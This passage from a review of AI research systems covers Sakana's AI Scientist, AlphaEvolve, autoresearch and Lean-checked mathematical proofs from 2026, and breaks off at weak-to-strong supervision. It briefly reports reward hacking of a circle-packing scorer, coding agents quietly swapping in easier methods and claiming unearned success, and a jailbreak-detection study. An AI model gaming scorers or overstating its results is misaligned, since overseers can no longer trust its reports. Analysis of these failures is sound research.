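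This search takes place within the four fixed experimental stages, from a preliminary investigation to ablations. The first stage ends when a basic prototype works. The second tunes settings such as the learning rate, and ends when training stabilises and the code has run on at least two datasets. The last two continue until they use up their budget. For the workshop trial, Lu and colleagues allowed 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with at most an hour of computing per node. At the end of each stage, the system reruns the best experiment with different random seeds to measure how much the result varies by chance.

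In one run, the system tested whether slowing the learning of certain weights would stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour. At the root node, it built a set of coloured digits in which colour was a misleading clue. At later nodes, it fixed a training crash, added photographs of faces and birds, corrected badly balanced test data, and varied parts of the method in ablations. The designers had set the order of the stages (tuning, main experiments, then ablations), but the system chose the datasets and repairs itself.

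### The ICLR workshop trial

In 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invited papers on methods that had failed to work as hoped. Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by version 2, out of 43 submissions in total, with the permission of the conference and the workshop organisers. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

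One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the successful paper, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance. They did not want to set a precedent before scientists had settled how to handle such work.

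The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If each submission had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least two of three would be accepted 78% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore a modest result, though three papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

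People also did a lot of selecting before anything reached the reviewers.

| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold |
| Label noise and calibration | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |

The researchers chose three papers from 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) had put the number of ideas at only about forty in *The AI Scientist-v2*, the earlier preprint on the trial. They compare the selection to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to submit. Nobody edited the chosen papers, and Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three without any selection, alongside many others. But the selection included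 checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea, and Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementation as a common failure. The trial therefore tested the system together with a human check for one of its main weaknesses. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so.

Two other companies, Autoscience and Intology, ran similar trials with their systems, Carl and Zochi respectively. According to Lu and colleagues, people wrote or edited parts of Carl's papers, steered Zochi's experiments, and drew Zochi's figures.

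### What the successful paper got wrong

The successful paper reported a negative result on compositional generalisation, a network's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as an arithmetic expression it has never seen. The system trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and penalised it for large changes between the representations of neighbouring items. The penalty was meant to help the network generalise, but it made no significant difference and sometimes made performance worse.

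When Sakana's researchers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the program had generated both sets at random without removing duplicates. This is a serious flaw in a study of generalisation, since a network can answer a repeated example from memory. If the penalty did improve results on unseen expressions, the repeated examples could have hidden the improvement. Repeating the runs with different random seeds didn't guard against this, since every run could share the same faulty method of generating data. The paper was still submitted after a human check of the code.

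The text also contained mistakes. It credited the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, and one of its figures contradicted its claims about a second network. It was also unclear about what the penalty applied to. The code penalized the representations of the input symbols, but a reader could easily think the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence. One of the two published reviews describes it that way, and that reviewer gave the paper its highest score, a 7, while apparently misunderstanding the method. The other published review had a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's form means that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

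The reviewers sensibly asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and for tests on other tasks and kinds of network. They could spot these gaps by reading the manuscript, but finding the duplicated data required reading the code.

### The Automated Reviewer and the link to model strength

Lu and colleagues needed a cheaper way to compare hundreds of papers. Their Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five independent reviews from a paper's text, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The same model then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper.

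They tested it on past ICLR submissions with known decisions. Because conferences reject most papers, a reviewer that always says no can look accurate, so the main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts + share of rejected papers that it rejects).

Rejecting every paper would score 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini may have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same papers. The Automated Reviewer was tested on papers from a different conference, so the comparison is only approximate.

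The averages are equal, but the Automated Reviewer errs towards accepting papers, while the human committee errs towards rejecting them. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee accepted only 48% of the first committee's choices and 17% of its rejects. The Automated Reviewer's leniency makes it a poor filter for a system that can produce hundreds of papers. The leniency is also easy to change. In a smaller test, telling the model to reject when unsure cut its wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised its wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%. With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer put all three workshop papers below the conference standard. It passed the one that the human reviewers had favoured only after the researchers recalibrated it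 for workshops.

Lu and colleagues then used it to score papers that The AI Scientist had written with different underlying models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when version 2 had more nodes for its experiments, from 4 up to 32. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models a "scaling law" and expects much more capable versions to follow.

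The trend is plausible because better models write better code. But newer models also write more persuasive prose, and a reviewer that sees only the text cannot tell which of the two raised the score. The samples were also small. Each model's average came from three or six papers, and the 30 scores for each computing budget came from five reviews of each of six papers.

### Two independent attempts

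*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) was the first thorough outside test of the system and covered version 1. The researchers asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

The evaluators had expected to give the system a prompt, but it needed a template that took 15 hours to write. It then generated ten ideas, and the evaluators added two of their own. The system labelled all twelve novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small groups of examples. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was supposed to compare four settings of a method, but the system used a setting of 2 every time.

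The other seven experiments became papers with a median of five references. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed that each paper cost about $6 in model fees and took three and a half hours of human work.

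They also tested the system's reviewer on ten human-written papers, half of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine, including four of the five accepted ones. Lu and colleagues later found that GPT-4o was similarly severe as a reviewer and rejected 88% of accepted papers. Their o4-mini reviewer follows much the same procedure but is lenient, so the verdict depends heavily on the model.

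Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tested their own pipeline at Lossfunk, an AI research group. Its six agents handled ideas, hypotheses, experiment plans, evaluation of results, revision and the paper's outline. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Code wrote the programs and the text. Each idea combined two existing papers, and the researchers asked those papers' authors for comments before choosing four to pursue. Three of the four failed during implementation or evaluation.

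Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring failure modes. One is a bias toward whatever was common in the training data. In a project on the card game Hanabi, the coding agent kept installing an abandoned software library. After switching to the correct one, it attributed an unrelated error to that library and switched back. Another is implementation drift, in which the agent replaces a difficult method with an easier one. In a project on planning by searching a tree of simulated futures, less than 1% of the training was done after an hour, so the agent replaced the tree search, which was the point of the study, with a standard method. A third is loss of memory and context. Over long sessions the coding agent lost earlier settings and invented new ones, and the first drafts of papers read like lists of experiments with no motivation.

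The agents were also prone to what Trehan and Chopra call overexcitement, declaring success after obvious failures and describing ordinary work as "the first ever". They lacked domain knowledge, and in one case went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline performed 95% below published results. Finally, they showed poor scientific taste in designing experiments. The tree-search project, for example, used a single random seed and a game so easy that both methods avoided every disaster, so the comparison could not have shown either to be better.

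The fourth idea succeeded and led to a paper on detecting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The paper showed that this method has fundamental weaknesses. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted it and 47 others out of 254 submissions. Three AI reviewers gave it 4, 6 and 4, where 4 is a borderline acceptance and 6 a strong one. The reviewer who gave it a 6 found no significant weaknesses. The only human reviewer gave it 4 and noted that the comparisons were mostly against simple baselines.

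This project also depended on people. At one point a person had to step in because the system had not detected that its output was degenerate, and the researchers did two rounds of editing with Claude Code, partly to tone down the claims. Four ideas are too few to show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra did not test which of their remedies worked. The models are also more than a year old. But the list is useful because most of these failures would be hard to detect in a well-written paper. For example, a reader would not know that the agent had abandoned the original method unless the paper said so.

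### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's newest system, released as open-source software, is meant to catch such failures before the writing begins. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which still follows a fixed sequence of stages but uses coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code to do the work within each one. Lange and colleagues kept the stages because, they say, free-running agents tend to stay close to their first ideas and make small changes that raise the score.

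A project starts with a task specification, which includes a starting program and a second program that scores attempts to improve on it. An optional third program tests the final result. A person can write the specification, or agents can draft it from a short description. When agents draft it, a separate check confirms that the search and the final test use different data, a kind of precaution the workshop paper lacked.

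Several workers then investigate in parallel, each through repeated cycles. At the start of a cycle, an ideation agent reads the project's history but cannot run experiments or change code. It must write down a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan, and a rubric listing the conditions a faithful implementation must meet. An execution agent then writes programs and tests them against this specification. Because the hypothesis is recorded before the results come in, an agent that switches to an easier method should fail the rubric.

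However, the rubric determines only whether the contract counts as complete. A program becomes a worker's new best when it passes the basic correctness checks and gets a higher score, whether or not it meets the rubric. A program that raises the score by departing from the plan can therefore become the starting point for the next cycle.

After the search, other agents run baselines and ablations on the winning program and study how it behaves. A writing agent drafts the paper and links each claim to the data behind it. During each revision, an auditing agent compares the text with the results and flags any overstatement. The design doesn't require a particular model. Across five test tasks, Lange and colleagues found that the choice of model affected paper scores more than the choice of coding scaffold did.

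### The ALIFE 2026 paper

Lange and colleagues used a development version of the system to write a paper for ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, and they present it as the work of human researchers using a tool. The paper is about Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without the standard method, backpropagation. Backpropagation passes detailed corrections backward through every layer, while Error Diffusion broadcasts an overall error signal to the whole network, which is closer to how some researchers think brains might learn.

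People chose the topic and the benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics. One rubric prohibited the system from secretly using backpropagation, which would have raised the scores and made the study pointless. The system worked out how to extend the method from two categories to many. Its networks reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The researchers then applied the best program to reinforcement-learning tasks, where the system adapted it further.

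Before submission, the researchers added 664 words to the system's draft (17.5% of its length) and deleted 405 (10.7%). These word counts understate the researchers' contribution. The draft claimed that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on the reinforcement-learning tasks. The researchers changed this to "performs on par with", an edit of a few words that removed one of the paper's main claims. They also checked every reference, removed several that did not support the text, and added the original work on Error Diffusion, which the draft had not cited.

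The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept, and the conference accepted the paper as a talk. The first reviewer found the methods and results sound. The second doubted that the paper suited the conference and asked for clearer notation, and the third wanted more intuition about how the method worked. In response, the researchers revised the paper more heavily than before. They added text, including new reinforcement-learning results, equal to 32.8% of the submitted version's word count, and deleted 15.6%. Lange and colleagues counted these changes and explained who did what, so they document the human contribution far better than most work in this field. The acceptance reflects the combined work of the system and several experienced researchers, and it cannot show how the unedited draft would have fared.

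### Why acceptance is weak evidence of discovery

Peer reviewers usually see only the manuscript, so they have to trust the reported results. This trust has some basis when the authors are human, because they generally know what their code did and risk their reputations if they misreport it. A pipeline can write a fluent account of an experiment that it did not run as described.

Negative results are especially hard to judge from the paper alone, because a failure caused by a coding mistake can look identical to one caused by a wrong idea. The ICLR workshop paper and Lossfunk's successful paper both reported negative results, to venues that welcomed them. Both findings may still be correct, but a pipeline that often gets implementations wrong will produce many failures that it can write up as findings.

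Chance and selection weaken the evidence further. At NeurIPS, the second committee turned down about half of the papers that the first had accepted, so a single favourable decision involves a good deal of luck. And if a system writes n papers, each with an independent probability p of being good enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 5% and 37 write-ups, the number produced for the workshop trial, this comes to 85%. The calculation assumes the write-ups were independent, and many of them shared an idea, but it still shows how an unreliable system can yield an acceptable paper if people can recognise the best one. Submitting a random sample of the system's papers, with code and data for the reviewers to inspect, would be far more informative.

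Lu and colleagues themselves advise against taking the papers' scientific content at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints of ideas worth following up. They have one encouraging example, an idea proposed by Version 1 that a human team later pursued, apparently independently, and published in *Physica D*. The human team carried it out better, and the idea was one of hundreds the system had generated.

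## Mathematics and algorithms, where a proof or a score settles the result

A referee has to take much less on trust with a mathematical result than with a report of an experiment, because a correct proof contains everything needed to check it, and for some problems a short program can do the checking. Both designs have produced their strongest results on problems that can be checked in these ways. Staged search loops came first, and in 2026 models given little more than the problem settled questions that had been open for decades.

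### The search loop of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in *Nature* in January 2024 and a more general successor, AlphaEvolve, in 2025. In both systems a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the scaffold feeds the best ones back to the model.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps in AlphaEvolve's loop. A person first supplies instructions, a simple starting program and the evaluator, which is also a program. The scaffold stores the starting program in a database. It then draws programs from the database, puts them into a prompt and asks the model for a change. It runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores the result. If the program works and ranks near the top, the scaffold adds it to the database, where later prompts can build on it. Otherwise the scaffold discards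 it. Either way, the loop then starts again.

AlphaEvolve deliberately keeps a variety of programs, because a search that always built on the single best one would soon get stuck on small variations of it. It can divide the programs into separate populations, called islands, or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

In AlphaEvolve, the model decides only what to change in the code, and the designers fixed everything else. This makes it a staged pipeline in a strict sense, although its developers call it a coding agent.

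FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges. In two dimensions the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and nobody knew the size of the largest cap set. FunSearch evolved a short function that gave each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the function's score was the number of points in the final set. The best function produced a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

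AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole programs instead of one function. Its most famous early result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The best general approach until then was to apply Strassen's 1969 method twice, which takes 49.

Anyone can verify FunSearch's cap set of 512 points by testing the points, without knowing how FunSearch found them. The test shows that a cap set of this size exists, but not whether a larger one does. A score can settle a claim that some object is at least this good, but a claim about every possible object, such as that no larger cap set exists, needs a proof.

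*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that, across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. It also cites work that used AlphaEvolve to show that certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately. The method also works without Google's software or models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

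The loop runs without supervision, but preparing it can take a lot of expert work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering constraints they had left out and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. If a scorer for packing circles into a square tolerates small rounding errors, the search may well settle on circles that overlap by exactly the tolerated amount. This is a case of reward hacking, and somebody has to notice it and tighten the scorer.

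### Autoresearch, the lightest version

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reduced the loop to one coding agent and a few files in autoresearch, a project released in March 2026. The agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. One file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The agent edits a second file, which contains the training code. A third contains the human instructions in ordinary English.

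The agent makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and reads the score, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It can run about a hundred experiments this way overnight. In Karpathy's own two-day run, the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 improvements that also worked on a larger model. Together they reduced the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

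Autoresearch gives the agent its loop only as a written instruction, with no database of programs and no code to enforce the steps. The agent can read its error messages and try any change within the training file. This is a mixed design, in which people set the scoring method and the rule for keeping changes, while the agent chooses the experiments.

Many of the agent's changes adjust settings such as the learning rate, which hyperparameter search software has done automatically for years without a language model. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the two approaches on the autoresearch task. When both could adjust only a fixed list of settings, the classical methods consistently did better. An agent that could edit the training code directly came much closer to matching them. The best results came from a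 hybrid, in which a language model was given the internal state of a classical optimiser and proposed some of its trials.

The study used small open models, so a frontier agent might do better. Still, an agent's rising score means little without such a comparison, because a simple optimiser given the same amount of compute might have raised it further.

### Generate, verify, revise

Google DeepMind also built Aletheia, a mathematics agent that it described in February 2026. Aletheia follows a fixed cycle in which a generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts the solution or the system reaches its limit on attempts. The generator can pursue any line of argument, whereas AlphaEvolve's model can only propose programs for an evaluator to run.

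Aletheia's verifier is a language model, so it can be wrong. Google DeepMind ran the system on 700 problems that a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures listed as open. Experts could clearly grade 200 of the candidate solutions, and 137 of those were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but did not answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. Only 13 were meaningfully correct, and some of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

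OpenAI had the same difficulty that month when it tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether proofs in such specialised fields are correct without expert review. The company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians analysed it.

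### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker removes most of this uncertainty. Lean, the most widely used one in this work, is a programming language in which people or models can state a theorem and write its proof in full. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules. A writer can leave a gap by putting "sorry" in place of an argument, but Lean reports these gaps, and it can list every axiom a proof depends on. If a proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, then the theorem follows from those axioms, barring a bug in the kernel.

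A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how, so one small project listed on Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, accepts contributions from any AI agent. Lean's kernel rechecks each one, so even an adversarial agent cannot add a false theorem to the library.

The main weakness is that Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement of the theorem, which may not match what mathematicians meant. A missing condition or a badly chosen definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, though these are usually far shorter than the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth knowing, and readers may learn nothing from a proof it accepts.

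Until recently, translating a major proof into Lean took years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken 11 days to write the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap in an earlier version that took a year to repair. Claude's proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean. A separate program confirmed that the theorem it proved matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics. The proof contributed no new theorem of comparable interest, but it showed that models can now produce machine-checked proofs on a scale that few human teams would attempt.

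### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The release is more informative than a list of successes because we also know that the model was given about 4,000 problems. It made progress on roughly 9% of them and, by OpenAI's count, fully solved about 6%.

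Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computing effort was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

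By October 10, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. In November, the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

The results also go well beyond what a search loop could settle with a score. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. One of the strongest concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver at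 the edge of the region, and that sliver narrows to nothing. The proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines of Lean, so an expert can quickly confirm that the machine-checked theorem is the intended one. OpenAI notes that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and it probably took much more computing than the average result.

Another manuscript settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its argument relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Such dependencies make machine checking more valuable, because one mistake in a widely used manuscript could undermine several others.

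A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he released millions of lines of Lean and described the proof as more than 250,000 pages long. Nobody could referee a proof of that length in the usual way.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

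3-SAT is a basic problem in computer science. Given n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions on at most three variables each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew exponentially with n. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. More precisely, the hypothesis is that for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps.

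A refutation needs an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. For example, n / log₂ n is 10% of n when n is 1,024 and 5% when n is about a million, and this percentage keeps falling towards zero. An exponent like that eventually drops below δn for any fixed δ > 0.

OpenAI announced such an algorithm on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists, and both companies formalised their results in Lean. The hypothesis is false, so the many theorems that assumed it are no longer evidence that other problems are hard. But *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not show that P equals NP, which would require far faster algorithms.

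It has no practical use either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the main bound in OpenAI's paper simply tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input. Szeider also found that the theorem proved in Lean gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. That bound is still below exponential, so the machine-checked theorem is enough to refute the hypothesis.

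### The invariant subspace problem

The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator has at least one vector that it only rescales, and the line through that vector is invariant. Such subspaces let mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

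The question was whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space. In the standard example, ℓ², each vector is an infinite list of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator is bounded if it stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, and a subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on ℓ² has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

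Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples for the invariant subspace problem in more general spaces in the 1980s, but the Hilbert space case remained open. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how easily experts could go wrong. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper after a gap was found within days. Enflo also argued for a positive answer in 2023.

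Not every bounded operator on ℓ² has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a counterexample. The operator is the limit of a sequence of operators built from increasingly large finite blocks. The proof assumes that such a subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

Claude's proof drew on a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which Claude read on November 5 while working on the problem. That result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which must stay invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces. OpenAI's construction separates its blocks with projections that commute with the operator, and the range of any such projection is an invariant subspace. Claude instead coupled copies of the same block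 through small perturbations, and it had the full proof by November 14.

The Lean proof differs slightly from the paper. For example, it takes the limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself addressed this by expanding every definition in the formal statement, and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and omits none of the problem's conditions. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate kernels, all of which accepted it.

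In one test, they deleted "closed" from the statement, and Lean correctly rejected the proof, because the theorem is false without that word. For any nonzero vector v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on, where T is the operator, form an invariant subspace. This subspace is never all of ℓ², because finite combinations of countably many vectors cannot fill a complete infinite-dimensional space.

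### What people did, and what the companies disclosed

A machine-checked proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show how much of the proof people contributed. Readers depend on the companies' own short accounts for that.

| Result | What people did | What is public about the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Supplied about 4,000 problems | Mostly one prompt to one agent; average computing effort; prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results |
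| OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | No detailed account | An internal AI system; scaffold undisclosed |
| Anthropic's refutation | Gave no input while the model found the core algorithm; later improved the presentation with Claude | An internal research model that produced 14 million tokens of output; scaffold undisclosed |
| Anthropic's invariant subspace counterexample | Read and confirmed the argument; improved the writing with Claude | An internal research model and the OpenAI construction it read; scaffold undisclosed |

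It is unclear from these accounts whether the scaffold included fixed steps, such as a separate call to criticise each draft or a rule for choosing among parallel attempts. Even a run described as "one prompt to one agent" could include such steps inside the service that runs the model. None of the four therefore establishes that open-ended agents outperform staged pipelines. They do show that people no longer need to break a hard problem into parts for the system.

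Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the core algorithm was discovered with "no human input", but somebody had still decided to work on 3-SAT. The website that hosts the paper labels the text as mostly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by humans. Anthropic can be confident that the theorem is true before any person has understood the whole argument.

The choice of problem can draw on other people's work. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, which resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) gives the number of agents. According to the company's account, quoted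 by Willison (2026) in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had resolved two of the prize problems, so it set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had the proof after 88 hours.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Alpöge, using Claude and Codex heavily. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI told Buckmaster that its model did not look up user data, but by his account the company did not answer a question about whether it had trained on the pair's Codex sessions. Even a rumour is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth a great deal of computing time.

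### Why reliable checking needs less structure

Designers of staged pipelines add steps partly to catch mistakes before they spread. When a final check catches every mistake, a system can do without many of those steps. A model can then follow a strange idea for hours, abandon it and start again, and a failure wastes only computing time.

The quality of the check matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model answers 4,000 problems, 372 of them correctly, and a checker accepts every correct answer. If the checker also accepts 10% of the wrong answers, 363 get through, and almost half of the accepted results are false. If it accepts 1% of them, 36 get through, and about one in eleven accepted results is false. A sound proof checker lets none through, as long as the formal statements express the problems correctly. Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems show what can happen when the last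 check is another language model.

This explanation has limits, since several of the 2026 proofs were formalised in Lean only after the model had found the argument. In the Navier–Stokes work, the formal proof took another 17 hours. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, describes the same order. An internal model solved ten long-standing problems using about $2,000 of tokens in total, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument. Lean could not have guided those searches. The models must have become much better at judging their own reasoning, and Lean mainly let everyone else trust the results.

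In some recent work, Anthropic reports that Claude often writes Lean code while it is still looking for a proof, and appears to use the partial proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it would run a numerical simulation. Lean's checker gives Claude feedback during the search, as the evaluator does in AlphaEvolve, but Claude decides what to check and when.

Long projects also need organisation, even when checking is reliable. In the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, dozens of Claude agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents could use Lean to reject a faulty proof, but not to decide which theorem to prove next or to find out whether another agent had already proved it.

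The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which, along with plain-language descriptions that agents can search. The agents used the graph to choose what to attempt next, and people added only occasional advice, such as asking them to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the final one. They needed a shared record of the work, but nobody had to fix the order of the steps.

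## Experiments comparing staged pipelines with open-ended agents

The mathematical results of 2026 show what both designs can achieve, but nobody compared them on those problems under matched conditions. More direct comparisons come from machine learning, where researchers can repeat one task many times with different scaffolds. The best known is Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, although its finding about fixed workflows is a small part of the study and is documented in little detail.

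### Weak-to-strong supervision

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a capable model with guidance from a less capable one. AI safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the experiment that Wen and colleagues reported in April 2026, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a language model with about half a billion parameters, took the place of the human supervisor and taught Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion.

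In the main task, a model reads two replies to a chat message and predicts which one people preferred. The weak model first learns from correct answers. It then labels new pairs of replies, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels without seeing the correct ones. If the strong model only imitates the weak model, it will learn the mistakes too. A good method gets it to use what it already knows and outperform the weak model.

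The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

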